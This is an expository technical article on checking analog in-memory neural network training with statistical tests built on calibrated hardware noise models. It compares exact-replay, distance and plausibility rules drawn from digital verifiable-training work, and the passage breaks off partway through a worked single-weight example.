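# Statistical verification of analog training against calibrated hardware noise simulators

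## Training in analog memory and the problem of checking it

Analog in-memory training stores a neural network's weights as the electrical conductances of tiny memory devices on a chip, and reads and changes them in place with electrical signals. This avoids most of the movement of weights between memory and processor, which takes time and energy on an ordinary digital chip. But two identical training steps, starting from the same weights and using the same data, leave the analog devices in slightly different states.

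Engineers can often tolerate the noise in analog chips, but it is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to check afterwards that a training run happened as the trainer reports it, because the usual check is to repeat part of the run and see whether the numbers match. One proposed replacement is a statistical test of whether the reported change in weights is a plausible outcome of the reported step, given a calibrated description of the chip's noise.

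### How a tile computes

The building block is the crossbar array, a grid of wires with a memory device at every crossing. An array and its converters form a *tile*. A 512 by 512 tile, for example, has 262,144 devices.

*Using the IBM Analog In-Memory Hardware Acceleration Kit for Neural Network Training* (Le Gallo, Lammie and colleagues, 2024) describes how an array of analog memory devices multiplies a matrix by a vector. Converters at the edge of the array turn the input numbers into voltages and apply them to the rows. Each device passes a current equal to its voltage times its conductance, and the currents in each column add up on a shared wire. Each column's total current is therefore a weighted sum of the inputs, which is what a neural network layer has to compute. A second set of converters turns these currents back into numbers. The array does the whole multiplication in one step,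 however large the matrix. Since a conductance cannot be negative, designers usually represent a weight by the difference between the conductances of two devices.

Training uses the same array in two directions. In the forward pass, activations go in on the rows. In the backward pass, error signals go in on the columns and the chip reads the result from the rows. The weight that joins input *j* to output *i* should then change in proportion to the activation *x<sub>j</sub>* times the error *δ<sub>i</sub>*. The chip makes this change with short voltage pulses, each of which slightly raises or lowers a device's conductance.

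### Three ways of updating the weights

*In-memory stochastic gradient descent* computes and applies weight updates in the array. The chip sends pulse trains along rows and columns at once, and a device changes only where the pulses overlap. Larger activations or errors produce more overlap, so on average each weight changes by about the right product of activation and error. This is very fast, but it requires devices that change in fine, even and symmetric steps. Only the stored activations and errors, the pulse-train settings and usually the activation functions are digital. Because the multiplication that determines the update happens in the devices, it leaves no digital record of the intended change.

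*Tiki-Taka* collects gradient information in one array, A, through the same overlapping pulses. The chip periodically reads A and uses the result to update a second array, W, which holds the weights. A later version adds a digital matrix, H, that averages the readings from A before passing them on. A verifier with a log of those readings can recompute H exactly, and therefore also the pulses that the controller should have sent to W. It can't exactly recompute how A changed between readings, because those changes are analog.

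*Mixed precision* moves the gradient out of the array altogether. Nandakumar, Le Gallo and colleagues tested this approach in *Mixed-Precision Deep Learning Based on Computational Memory* (2020). In their scheme, a digital processor calculates the desired change for each weight and adds it to a running total. When the total reaches the size of a typical single-pulse change, the controller fires a pulse and subtracts that amount. In their experiment, one pulse represented a weight change of 0.096. If the processor calculates a change of 0.03 for a weight four times in a row, the total reaches 0.12, one pulse fires, and 0.024 remains in the total. The controller does not check how much the device actually changed.

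The last scheme is the easiest to verify. It computes the gradient, the running total and the number of pulses digitally, so anyone with the same inputs can recompute them bit for bit, and the only remaining uncertainty is how that number of pulses changed the particular device. However, the activations and errors used in the calculation come from the analog array, so the verifier has to rely on the trainer's log of converter readings and needs a reason to trust it. The digital work for an *n* by *n* matrix also grows with *n*², compared with *n* for the other two schemes, which removes part of analog training's speed advantage.

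### Where the noise comes from

*Programming error* is the difference between the change a pulse should have made and the one it made. Some of it is systematic, because devices respond less near the end of their range and many step up more easily than down. The rest has two sources that a verifier needs to distinguish.

*Pulse-to-pulse variation* is the random difference between one device's responses to identical pulses. In phase-change memory, where a pulse partly crystallises a speck of glassy material, Nandakumar and colleagues trace it to the randomness of crystallisation. *Device-to-device variation* is a fixed difference between devices that ought to be identical, and it can be severe. In *Forward-only learning in memristor arrays with month-scale stability*, Renaudineau, Diallo and colleagues (2026) applied series of pulses to 1,268 devices, each pulse meant to lower the conductance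 slightly. Conductance fell almost linearly in most devices, but a minority showed no clear trend, and in some it rose.

The fixed differences between devices can be larger than the random variation. For one molecular device, *Continuous Kinetic Model of Counterion-Mediated Redox Switching in 14-Bit Molecular Memristors* (2026) gives a pulse-to-pulse variation of 31.9 nanosiemens (a unit of conductance) and a device-to-device mismatch of 107.2 nanosiemens, more than three times as much. In principle this helps with checking, because a verifier can measure a fixed difference once and allow for it afterwards, which isn't possible with random variation.

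*Read noise* is the fluctuation between successive readings of a device that has not been reprogrammed. In the same molecular device, it ranges from 27.2 to 80.5 nanosiemens, depending on the conductance. *Drift* is a slow change in conductance over time. Renaudineau and colleagues programmed 3,456 devices to between 16 and 100 microsiemens. After 90 days, 90.7% had moved by less than 3 microsiemens. They consider this high stability, and it is for their purposes, but nearly one device in ten had moved by at least that much. In phase-change devices, Nandakumar and colleagues found that drift restarts with every pulse, so a device's reading depends on when it last received one.

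The circuits around the devices add their own errors. Converters round values, amplifiers add noise, and large currents cause the voltage to drop along the wires.

### How far analog training has got

Analog training has not scaled very far on real chips. *Making Analog Training Scale* (Wu, Gokmen and colleagues, 2026) tabulates analog training studies and marks which ones ran the learning task on physical hardware. It counts only networks whose matrix and convolution weights are all in analog arrays. The largest physical entry dates from 2018 and has about 205,000 weights. The experiment by Nandakumar and colleagues was slightly smaller, with 198,760 weights on 397,520 phase-change devices, trained to recognise handwritten digits.

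Training described as "physical" may still run partly in software. Nandakumar and colleagues read the conductances from the chip and used the readings in the forward and backward passes. They did not use the device currents to multiply during training, though a separate experiment suggested that doing so would have made little difference. In 2026, Renaudineau and colleagues used up to 8,064 devices. For a single-layer network, they ran both the multiplications and the pulses on the chip and calculated the gradients in software. For two-layer networks, they emulated the multiplications too.

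Wu and colleagues trained a language model in simulation with about 123.5 million analog weights, some 600 times as many as the largest physical network. They used IBM's Analog Hardware Acceleration Kit (AIHWKit), an open-source simulator that reproduces the behaviour of analog tiles within ordinary machine-learning software. They calibrated its device settings to measurements of electrochemical memory. The model did somewhat worse than its digital counterpart at every size, but improved with size at nearly the same rate. Most of those runs used a single random seed.

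Researchers usually measure a few devices and simulate the network. *All-in-One Analog AI Hardware* (2025) reports measurements on real resistive memory, followed by simulated training of a 235,000-parameter network in AIHWKit. *In-memory Training on Analog Devices with Limited Conductance States* (2025) lists the lack of hardware tests among its limitations.

Commercial chips are larger, but most are not designed for training in analog memory. *TetraMem 12nm analog chip* (Peddie, 2026) describes a design that the company says will hold up to 64 million weights at four-bit precision, for audio, vision and small language models. The AX100 from the Chinese firm Anatrix is more relevant to training, since the company says it calculates parameter updates more efficiently. According to Global Times' *Chinese firm unveils world’s first fully integrated analog chip*, however, the AX100 solves matrix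 equations in a circuit that settles to the answer, which differs from training weights stored in analog memory.

Machines for analog training do not yet exist at the scale where most people would want to check them.

### Why check a training run, and how

One reason to check training is commercial, since a client who pays someone else to train a model cannot see whether the provider ran every step or used all the data. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) points to services such as Gensyn, which aims to pool many computers whose owners have no particular reason to trust one another. A cryptographic proof of the whole computation would let the client check the work, but practical proofs of training have so far worked only for simple models such as linear and logistic regression.

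The other reason is regulation. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) asks how a government could verify that a company or another government is following agreed rules on large training runs, such as limits on total computation or bans on certain training data. He proposes three measures. Firmware on each specialised chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the weights in the chip's memory. The developer keeps a transcript of the run, with the data, settings and intermediate copies of the weights, which an inspector can use to verify that the declared training leads to the snapshots. The authorities track the supply of chips so that nobody can stockpile them secretly. Shavit assumes an opponent who may have a state's resources but will break the rules only if he can still appear compliant.

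Shavit wrote with digital accelerators in mind. On an analog chip, the weights are physical states, so even a snapshot of them is a measurement and contains read noise.

Both uses depend on re-execution. During training, the trainer periodically saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints, and records the data and settings for the steps in between. The verifier picks a stretch of the run, loads the checkpoint at its start, repeats the steps and compares the result with the next checkpoint. Because the trainer does not know in advance which stretches the verifier will pick, repeating a modest number of them can make large-scale cheating risky.

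This procedure is already difficult on digital chips. They can add the same numbers in a different order and round differently, so honest repeats may disagree in the last digits. A verifier can allow for this with a tolerance, but a forger can exploit it. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* cites demonstrations of such forgeries against "proof of learning", the 2021 checkpoint scheme on which Shavit builds. The paper's remedy is to control the nondeterminism.

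That remedy has no obvious counterpart for a pulse that rearranges atoms. As an illustration, suppose that each device in a 512 by 512 tile independently had a 99% chance of giving the same digital reading after a repeated step, which is a generous assumption. The chance that all 262,144 devices would repeat their readings is then about one in 10<sup>1144</sup>, so an exact match would be grounds for suspicion.

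The verifier also cannot start from exactly the same state, because restoring a checkpoint means programming it into analog devices, which introduces error. If those devices are on a second chip, their fixed quirks also differ from those of the first. These differences then compound during training, because each new gradient depends on the weights left by the previous pulses. Renaudineau and colleagues ran their single-layer experiment five times and obtained final accuracies between 65.3% and 76.7%, although the runs may have differed in more than device noise.

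### The statistical proposal

The verifier could check whether the claimed weight updates are plausible, rather than whether they can be reproduced exactly. A noise model gives a probability distribution for what a device or tile does, given its state and the signals applied to it. AIHWKit contains such models for several kinds of device. From the starting weights, data and settings that the trainer declares for a training step, the model predicts the mean and standard deviation of each weight's update. The verifier computes a residual for each weight by subtracting the mean from the claimed update and dividing by the standard deviation. If the trainer ran the step as declared and the model is accurate, the residuals should scatter around zero with a standard deviation of about one. The residuals may not fit this pattern if the trainer used other data or made up the updates without running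 the step.

No one seems to have built a statistical check of analog training. A search in late 2026 found no published example, and the nearest match, *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, concerns digital hardware.

One reason to doubt that verification would be easy is that the noise model may not be trustworthy. The trainer may well own the chip, and may have supplied the measurements behind the model. A model that overstates the noise would make almost any update look plausible, while one that understates it would cause honest trainers to fail the check. Wu and colleagues warn that work done in simulation remains exposed to mismatch between the device model and a particular chip. That mismatch reduces accuracy in their setting, but in verification it would produce wrong verdicts.

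The other is power, the probability that the test rejects a step that departed from the declaration. It has to be high while the false alarm rate, the probability of rejecting an honest step, stays low. According to Rambler's *Разработан способ обучения нейросетей на мемристорах*, a Russian news report on a paper in *Nature Communications*, researchers found that the weight changes required by training are typically 10 to 100 times smaller than the noise of the memory devices. At that ratio, a single weight provides almost no evidence of whether the step was honest, so the test has to pool many weights to have any power.

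The same researchers' remedy might make checking slightly easier. It skips most of the small changes and occasionally applies a full-sized one, with a probability that keeps the average right, so fewer than one weight in a thousand changes at each step. A verifier who knew which weights were due for a pulse would have far fewer weights to check and a larger change to look for in each. Mixed precision has a similar effect because its buffer accumulates changes until they add up to a whole pulse.

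## Three rules for accepting a claimed training step

A verifier can recompute a training step from the starting weights, data and settings that the trainer declares. The verifier then needs a rule for deciding whether the claimed update *u* agrees with the recomputed update *v*.

- The *identity rule* accepts the claim if *u* equals *v*, bit for bit.
- The *distance rule* accepts it if *d*(*u*, *v*) ≤ δ. Here *d* is some measure of distance, such as the square root of the summed squared differences, and δ is a tolerance that the verifier fixes beforehand.
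- The *plausibility rule* starts from a probability distribution for honest updates. The verifier calculates a score from *u* and rejects the claim if the score is among the most extreme that honest steps would produce, say the most extreme 1%. That percentage is the false alarm rate.

A verifier who uses the identity rule assumes there is no noise. The distance rule requires a rough idea of how large the noise is. For the plausibility rule, the verifier needs the noise's whole distribution, including how often large errors occur and whether errors in different weights are correlated, but only this rule comes with a stated false alarm rate. The distance and plausibility rules overlap, since a verifier who measures honest errors and sets δ so that 99% of them fall within it is already using some probability. Several of the systems below do roughly this.

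### Identical results

Most digital training runs on graphics processors (GPUs), which can get different results for the same sum if they add the numbers in a different order. For example, the sum of 10.02, 13.1628 and 0.2 in 32-bit arithmetic can differ depending on which number is added last, and the difference can remain after rounding to 16 bits. Different types of GPU split the same sum among different numbers of processing units, so they often add in different orders.

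*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* describes a way to remove this disagreement. The trainer and auditor both compute in 64-bit arithmetic and round to 32 bits after each layer. Their GPUs' results differ only in the last few bits, so rounding usually makes them identical. Rounding fails when a value lies almost halfway between two 32-bit numbers, because one GPU may round up and the other down. The trainer therefore logs the direction of rounding in these cases, and the auditor rounds the same way.

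With this method, the weights matched exactly for every pairing of three NVIDIA GPU types. The tests covered full training of ResNet-50, an image classifier with 23 million weights, and fine-tuning of GPT-2, a language model with 117 million. The auditor had to correct only about 20 to 25 roundings per training step. The method added 20 to 40% to the trainer's time and 30 to 70% to the auditor's. It also required a compressed log of 96 megabytes per step for ResNet-50 or 20 megabytes for GPT-2.

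Exact agreement also makes disputes easy to settle. The two parties can compare short hashes of their weights to find the first checkpoint where the hashes differ. Changing a single bit of the weights changes the hash completely, so this method works only under the identity rule.

On GPUs of the same type, the researchers got identical weights from repeated runs without a rounding log, as long as they kept the software version, random seed and deterministic settings the same. They had to replace one random-number routine, which gave different values for long inputs even with the same seed. There is similar evidence from inference, the use of a model after training. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which 1,000 runs of one prompt through the same software produced 80 different outputs, although the model was set to pick its most likely word every time. The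 same work showed that routines whose results do not depend on how many requests the server is handling can remove much of this variation and give identical results on fixed hardware. So GPU results often repeat bit for bit, but only if everything that affects the order of arithmetic is kept the same.

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) builds a checking system on the identity rule. At every update, the trainer's software multiplies the weights by fixed matrices, hashes the result and adds it to a signed record, in which each update has to begin where the previous one ended. Occasional replays compare a recorded update with the output of the declared training function, and any difference makes the update invalid. For a model with about 2 billion weights, the system increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11%. Liu and Sharma prove that an honest trainer always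 passes, but the proof requires every honest step to match the declared function exactly. A carefully configured GPU can meet that condition, but an analog chip can't, so the system would class all of the chip's honest steps as invalid.

### A fixed distance

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) uses the distance rule in the checkpoint scheme that Shavit builds on. The verifier repeats a stretch of training and accepts it if the final weights lie within δ of the trainer's next checkpoint. The threshold δ must be larger than the reproduction error, which is the distance between honest repeats of the same steps. To distinguish a repeat from an independently trained model, δ must also be far smaller than the distance between two models that independent parties train from different starting weights, with the data in a different order.

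For ResNet-20, a small image classifier, repeating a single step gave an error of only about 0.001 of the distance between independent models. But repeating all 78,000 steps gave an error of 0.955 on the same scale, even with the same starting weights and batches of data, so the copy ended up almost as far from the original as an unrelated model would. Because rounding errors compound, the distance rule works only over fairly short stretches, although Jia and colleagues found that one checkpoint per pass through the data was often enough.

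The same experiments qualify the evidence for exact repetition. Turning on deterministic operations in PyTorch, a common machine-learning library, reduced the full-run error for ResNet-20 to 0.569 but did not produce a similar improvement for ResNet-50.

The scheme does not specify how to choose δ within the permitted range. Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, examine whether a best value exists. Suppose that honest repeats of a step scatter around their mean in a continuous distribution, and draw a ball of radius δ around that mean. As the ball grows, the share of honest updates inside it rises smoothly from zero to one. If the verifier must accept 99% of honest updates, there is therefore a smallest δ that achieves this.

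False updates have a distribution too, which depends on how people cheat. By the same reasoning, there is a largest δ that accepts no more than, say, 1% of them. If this upper limit is below the smallest δ that accepts enough honest updates, no threshold meets both requirements, and the verifier must tolerate more false alarms or less power.

Fang and colleagues prove that these limits exist, but their proof doesn't give the values. To calculate the lower limit, a verifier needs the distribution of honest error for the particular checkpoint and settings. Nobody has a precise model of this distribution for GPUs because it depends on the trainer's hardware and software. Jia and colleagues avoided the problem by assuming that the noise has the same distribution at every step, which let them use one δ for the whole run. Fang and colleagues show that a constant threshold can be too loose. Researchers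 have since produced false training records that pass the check and take less computation than honest training.

As a partial remedy, Fang and colleagues make the threshold proportional to the size of the update, which also limits how far the claimed and recomputed updates can differ in direction. This stopped every attack known at the time, but they could not show that it was the best rule. Finding the best rule remains an open problem because there is no noise model.

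Analog chips are far noisier than GPUs, but their engineers already write noise models to simulate training. If those models are accurate enough, a verifier of analog training has the noise model that Fang and colleagues lacked.

### Plausibility and the meaning of a pass

The plausibility rule is a hypothesis test. Its null hypothesis, the statement that the test may reject, is that the claimed update *u* is a random draw from

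P(*u* | *W*, *D*, *S*, *M*),

where *W* stands for the declared starting weights, *D* for the declared data, *S* for the declared settings and *M* for the noise model. The settings include everything the trainer controls that affects the update, such as the learning rate and the pulse-train settings.

The test judges the trainer's declarations and *M* together, so the null hypothesis must include both. If the claimed update is extremely improbable, either an honest trainer was unlucky or at least one of these assumptions is wrong, and the test alone cannot show which. A trainer who secretly used other data could fail, and so could an honest trainer whose chip has aged since the calibration. A verifier who forgets that *M* could be wrong will treat every rejection as evidence of cheating.

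A pass shows that the claimed update is not unusual for an honest step, but it does not show that the hardware performed the step. Anyone who has the noise model can run the declared step in a simulator such as AIHWKit and submit one random outcome. If the model is accurate, this simulated update passes exactly as often as a real one. That may not matter to a client who wants a properly trained model, since the simulation had to work through the same data and calculate the same update, but it would matter a great deal to a regulator who wants to know what a particular chip was doing.

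A step that differs only slightly from the declared one may also pass, because their predicted distributions overlap almost completely. The test also does not check the starting weights, so if they came from an undeclared training run, only a check of the earlier steps could reveal it.

Jia and colleagues already use a plausibility rule for a network's initial weights. These are usually random numbers, so the verifier checks whether they could have come from the distribution that the trainer declares. The verifier applies the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the cumulative distribution of the observed weights and the declared one. At a 1% significance level, the test detected a departure from the initial distribution after an average of seven training steps for ResNet-20 and one for ResNet-50. But it would pass any fresh set of random numbers from the right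 distribution. This is acceptable for initial weights, because one random draw is normally as good as another, but for a training step the verifier wants to know that this particular step happened.

### Calibrating on honest runs

A verifier without a noise model can still measure how much honest results vary. Karvonen and colleagues do this for language model inference. Their null hypothesis is that the provider followed the agreed specification and any discrepancies are harmless numerical noise. The alternative is that the provider deviated from the specification, for instance by running a cheaper, compressed version of the model.

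Language models choose each token (a word or part of a word) partly at random, so the provider and the verifier share a random seed. The verifier feeds the provider's text through a trusted copy of the model and works out which token the copy would have chosen at each position. The score is zero if the tokens match, and otherwise it is the margin by which the copy rated its own token above the provider's. The verifier averages the scores over many tokens and compares the average with a threshold set from honest runs.

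More than 98% of tokens matched exactly, so a single token provides very little evidence. With 300 tokens, the test could almost perfectly distinguish the original model from a version with its weights compressed to four bits. The area under the curve was above 0.999 (1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is chance). Storing the model's record of earlier tokens at lower precision is a subtler change, which typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect.

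The results also depended on which hardware the verifier counted as honest. For one model, pooling results from two GPU types widened the range of honest scores so much that the test missed a small change in the randomness of the text. The test detected the same change when the provider and the verifier used matching hardware and software. One legitimate software library behaved so differently that Karvonen and colleagues left it out of their main pool. Whether to include it depended on how much variation a user should tolerate, which more measurement could not have settled.

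In *TAO*, Yao, Su and colleagues (2026) also work on inference, but they calibrate each operation in the network separately. They ran 50 inputs per model on several types of GPU. For each operation and pair of GPUs, they recorded the percentiles of the differences between the outputs. They took the largest value at each percentile across all pairs and inputs, and multiplied it by three as a safety margin.

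Typical differences were between 0.000001 and 0.00001. For language models, the measured errors were 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the worst-case limits that Yao and colleagues derived from IEEE 754, the standard for rounding on digital chips. Their tests on 1,000 honest inputs produced no false alarms, though by the usual statistical rule of thumb the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%. None of their simulated attacks succeeded within the measured thresholds, but up to 2.4% succeeded for one language model when they used a worst-case limit instead.

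These thresholds form an envelope around the errors that occurred during calibration, widened by a factor that Yao and colleagues chose. They are not quite a noise model, because they don't specify how likely an honest result is to fall outside that envelope.

*OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to training. A committee replays randomly chosen stretches of the run and compares its gradients with those the trainer's record implies. The committee compares gradients because later operations, such as clipping and scaling, can shrink a deviation before it reaches the weights. *OVIG* sets the acceptance boundary from percentiles of the differences between honest replays on different GPUs. This boundary rejected fewer than 0.5% of honest results under fixed training settings, and at most 1.1% when reused with different data, layers or hardware. The security argument assumes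 that whoever calibrates the boundary does so honestly.

*SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) combines a plausibility check with a distance check. The verifier trains a reference model from the same published plan and compares its gradients with those of the submitted run, using summary statistics such as their size and spread in each batch. It also replays a few random segments and checks that they end close to the trainer's checkpoints. In tests on networks with 100,000 to 500,000 weights, similar in size to the largest analog networks trained on physical hardware, the system rejected 0 to 4.4% of honest runs.

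Most of the accuracy came from the replays. The statistics exposed tampering that strongly affected every gradient, but fabricated runs that reused genuine statistics looked no more unusual than honest ones, so passing the statistical check did not show that a run was honest. Replay did catch the fabrications. If half the segments are fabricated, for example, five random replays will hit at least one of them about 97% of the time. Analog training makes this kind of replay difficult.

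### When the noise is as large as the update

On digital hardware, the rounding error in one step is tiny compared with the update, so Jia and colleagues can suggest setting δ to about the average size of an update and still expect honest trainers to pass. In analog training, the error in one step can be as large as the update or even larger.

Suppose that each of the 262,144 weights in a tile should change by a tenth of the standard deviation of its noise, and that the noise is normally distributed and independent from weight to weight. Measured in those standard deviations, an honest update will be about 512 (the square root of the number of weights) from the predicted mean, and almost always between 509 and 515. To accept 99% of honest steps, the distance rule therefore needs a δ of about 514. But a trainer who does nothing and reports the starting weights unchanged is only about 51 from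 the predicted mean, and so passes by a much wider margin than an honest trainer.

Making δ proportional to the update, as Fang and colleagues propose, would instead make the test too strict. The predicted update has a length of only 51, so a threshold of that size would reject almost every honest step. The replay check in SciCheck would have a similar problem because it measures the discrepancy relative to how far the weights moved. After a single analog step, an honest discrepancy would be about as large as the movement.

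The plausibility rule does better because it can reject a claim for being too close to the prediction. Honest residuals should have a standard deviation of about one, while the idle trainer's would all be about a tenth in size. Karvonen and colleagues deliberately ignore results that agree unusually well, since a provider who happens to have the same hardware as the verifier has done nothing wrong. On an analog chip, unusually good agreement would be suspicious. A more careful cheat would add artificial noise of the right size, leaving as evidence only the missing shift of a tenth of a standard deviation in each weight, which a test could detect only with enough statistical power.

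The identity rule still works for the digital parts of analog training, such as the gradients and pulse counts in mixed precision, and a rounding log can help if the two parties have different GPUs. OVIG's comparison of gradients could work there too, but not for in-memory stochastic gradient descent, which leaves no digital gradient to compare. Hashed records and random selection of steps work for any analog scheme, because neither depends on the size of the noise. They stop a trainer from changing the record later, but not from committing to a false converter reading.

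Of the calibrated methods, DiFR is the best template for an analog test because it has an explicit null hypothesis, pools its score over many weak observations and sets its threshold from honest runs. It would be much weaker on analog hardware, though, because it uses a shared seed to remove nearly all the randomness from text generation, and a memory device has no seed to share. When Karvonen and colleagues used a simpler score that doesn't need the seed, they needed about 5 to 10 times as many samples to detect some changes, such as compressed weights.

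TAO's generous margins would not transfer well either. Tripling a threshold of 0.00001 barely weakens a test, but tripling one that is already as large as the update would make the test accept almost any result. Analog hardware also has no counterpart to IEEE 754 from which a verifier could derive a worst-case limit. And an envelope pooled over many devices would treat their fixed differences as random noise. A useful analog test needs a separate prediction for each device, based on its present conductance and the pulses it has received.

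## What a noise model predicts for one weight update

AIHWKit can predict each weight's update separately because it simulates training down to the individual pulse. It models the noise from the forward-pass multiplication, the backward-pass multiplication and the pulses that change the weights. A verifier can use whatever the trainer records about the step to narrow the range of updates that honest training could have produced. In-memory stochastic gradient descent leaves the most to predict because all three operations are analog.

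### The noisy multiplication

In the forward pass, as Le Gallo and colleagues describe it, output *i* of a tile is

*y<sub>i</sub>* = *α<sub>i</sub>* · ADC[ Σ<sub>*j*</sub> (*w<sub>ij</sub>* + *σ*<sub>w</sub>*ξ<sub>ij</sub>*) · (DAC[*x<sub>j</sub>*] + *σ*<sub>in</sub>*ξ<sub>j</sub>*) + *σ*<sub>out</sub>*ξ<sub>i</sub>* ] + *β<sub>i</sub>*.

Here *x<sub>j</sub>* is the input to row *j*, *w<sub>ij</sub>* is the stored weight, and DAC is the input converter, which rounds *x<sub>j</sub>* to one of the voltages it can produce. Each *ξ* is a fresh draw from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation one, so the *σ* in front of it sets the size of the noise: *σ*<sub>in</sub> for the input voltages, *σ*<sub>w</sub> for the devices and *σ*<sub>out</sub> for the output circuits. The shared wire adds up the products, and ADC is the output converter, which rounds the total and cuts off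 anything outside its range. *α<sub>i</sub>* converts the reading into the network's units, and *β<sub>i</sub>* adds the layer's bias, a constant offset.

The tutorial's typical settings scale the largest weight and the largest input to 1. On this scale, *σ*<sub>w</sub> is 0.01, *σ*<sub>out</sub> is 0.04 and *σ*<sub>in</sub> is zero. The input converter has 254 steps between −1 and 1, and the output converter has 254 steps between −10 and 10. The simulator also approximates the voltage drop along the wires.

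The noise of a single device is small, but it adds up over hundreds of devices. In one simulation, Le Gallo and colleagues used a 512 by 512 tile whose weights had a standard deviation of 0.246, and set half of the inputs to zero. If the other inputs are spread evenly up to 1, the equation gives about 0.09 of device noise in each output, in addition to the 0.04 from the output circuits. A typical output is about 2.3, so the total error is 4 or 5%.

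This noise affects the weight update only through the activations and errors. The chip sets its pulses from the digital values that the converters output, so a verifier with a trustworthy log of those values does not need to model how noise got into them. Without the log, the verifier has to allow for all the values that the activations and errors might have taken. An activation that is 5% too high would raise a mean update of 0.0031 only to about 0.0033, but it would affect every weight on that row.

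### The backward pass

The backward pass uses the same equation with the rows and columns exchanged, and it can have its own noise settings. It is more sensitive to noise because the error signals shrink as the network learns, while the circuit noise stays the same. Gokmen, Onen and Haensch (2017), in *Training Deep Convolutional Neural Networks with Resistive Cross-Point Devices*, simulated a small image classifier that stopped learning at an error rate of about 10% when the backward pass had noise of 0.06.

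Their remedy, noise management, divides all the errors by the largest one before the multiplication and multiplies the result by it afterwards, which shrinks the noise in the same proportion as the errors. They combined this with bound management, in which the chip halves the inputs, repeats the multiplication and doubles the result if an output exceeds the converter's range. With both techniques, the classifier's error rate fell from more than 10% to about 1.7%.

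AIHWKit includes both techniques, which make the size of the noise vary from one multiplication to the next. An output that needed two halvings carries four times the usual noise. A verifier who predicts the errors, rather than reading them from a log, would therefore also need a record of the scaling factors.

### From pulse trains to weight changes

AIHWKit's update follows a scheme from *Acceleration of Deep Neural Network Training with Resistive Cross-Point Devices* (Gokmen and Vlasov, 2016) for multiplying two numbers without a multiplier. The pulse trains on the rows and columns overlap and have the same number of time slots. In each slot, row *j* carries a pulse with probability proportional to the activation *x<sub>j</sub>*, and column *i* carries one with probability proportional to the error *δ<sub>i</sub>*. A pulse on only one wire applies half the programming voltage, which should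 barely affect the device. If both wires carry a pulse, the device receives the full voltage and its weight moves by one step.

The probability of a coincidence is the product of the two pulse probabilities, which gives

mean update = *L* · *s* · *C*² · *x<sub>j</sub>* · *δ<sub>i</sub>*.

Here *L* is the number of slots, *s* is the mean step and *C* converts activations and errors into probabilities. The controller sets *C* so that *L* · *s* · *C*² equals the learning rate.

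A longer train averages out the randomness if the steps become smaller in proportion. But a finished chip has a fixed step, so a longer train needs rarer pulses to keep the same learning rate. Gokmen and colleagues point out that the variance then stays the same. In their simulations, going from 10 slots to 40 brought no improvement, but going down to one slot improved accuracy. With one slot, the pulse probabilities become so high that a pulse is often certain, although no weight can move by more than one step per update.

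AIHWKit uses at most 31 slots by default, and fewer for small updates. It also offers deterministic pulse trains, which would make verification much easier.

Rasch, Moreda and colleagues (2021) explain in *A flexible and fast PyTorch toolkit for simulating training and inference* that AIHWKit draws the random pulse trains and applies the coinciding pulses to each device in sequence. They contrast this with DNN+NeuroSim, which calculates the weight change digitally and then adds device variation. They say that approach dramatically underestimates the noise for a chip that multiplies with overlapping pulses. A verifier who used it on such a chip would reject honest updates.

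### What one pulse does

The simplest device model is the *constant-step* model. Each coincidence changes the weight according to

*w* ← *w* ± *s<sub>ij</sub>* (1 + *σ*<sub>p</sub>*ξ*),

and the weight stops when it reaches the device's upper or lower bound. The device's own mean step, *s<sub>ij</sub>*, represents device-to-device variation, and the simulator draws it once, when it creates the tile. The random term *σ*<sub>p</sub>*ξ* represents pulse-to-pulse variation, and the simulator draws it again for every pulse.

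IBM's *aihwkit.simulator.configs.devices module*, the documentation for these models, gives a default mean step of 0.001, with 30% variation from pulse to pulse and 30% from device to device. The bounds average ±0.6 and also vary by 30%. Upward and downward steps differ slightly, by an amount fixed for each device. These defaults closely match the baseline device in Gokmen and colleagues' simulations.

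In the *soft-bounds* model, steps shrink as the weight approaches a bound:

upward step = *s<sub>ij</sub>* (1 − *w*/*b*<sub>max</sub>), downward step = *s<sub>ij</sub>* (1 − *w*/*b*<sub>min</sub>),

where *b*<sub>max</sub> is the upper bound and *b*<sub>min</sub> the lower, which is negative. With a mean step of 0.001 and bounds of ±0.6, a device at a weight of 0.3 moves up by 0.0005 per pulse but down by 0.0015. One pulse in each direction leaves it 0.001 lower than before, so even balanced pulses gradually push its weight towards zero.

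A verifier using this model therefore needs to know each weight's current value, though only roughly. An error of 0.05 in that value changes the predicted step by 0.00008, or 8% of the nominal step.

The soft-bounds model also needs a rule for how the noise changes as the steps shrink. AIHWKit can either scale the noise down with the step or leave it at full size. At a weight of 0.54, nine-tenths of the way to the upper bound, an upward pulse adds 0.0001 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.00003 if the noise is scaled and 0.0003 if it isn't. The choice may matter little for a network's accuracy, but a verifier who chose wrongly would misjudge the update noise of every weight near a bound by a factor of up to ten.

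Both models ignore pulses that don't coincide. Gokmen and Vlasov found that training works well if a half-voltage pulse causes less than a tenth of the change of a full-voltage one, but an effect that small can still matter to a verifier. With 31 slots and a pulse probability of 0.316 on each wire, a device receives about 3 full-voltage pulses and 13 half-voltage ones. If each half-voltage pulse had a tenth of the effect of a full-voltage one, together they would add 0.0013 to a mean update of 0.0031.

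### One weight, worked by hand

This example estimates the noise in a single weight update with the constant-step model. The values are illustrative and do not describe a measured chip. Suppose an update has 31 slots, pulses coincide in each slot with probability 0.1, and the device has AIHWKit's default settings: a mean step of 0.001, with 30% variation of each kind.

IBM's *Source code for aihwkit.simulator.presets.devices* includes a ready-made device based on Gokmen and Vlasov's specifications. It has the same two 30% figures but a step of 0.0016, because it scales the weight range to ±1. Using that device would scale every weight change in this example by 1.6.

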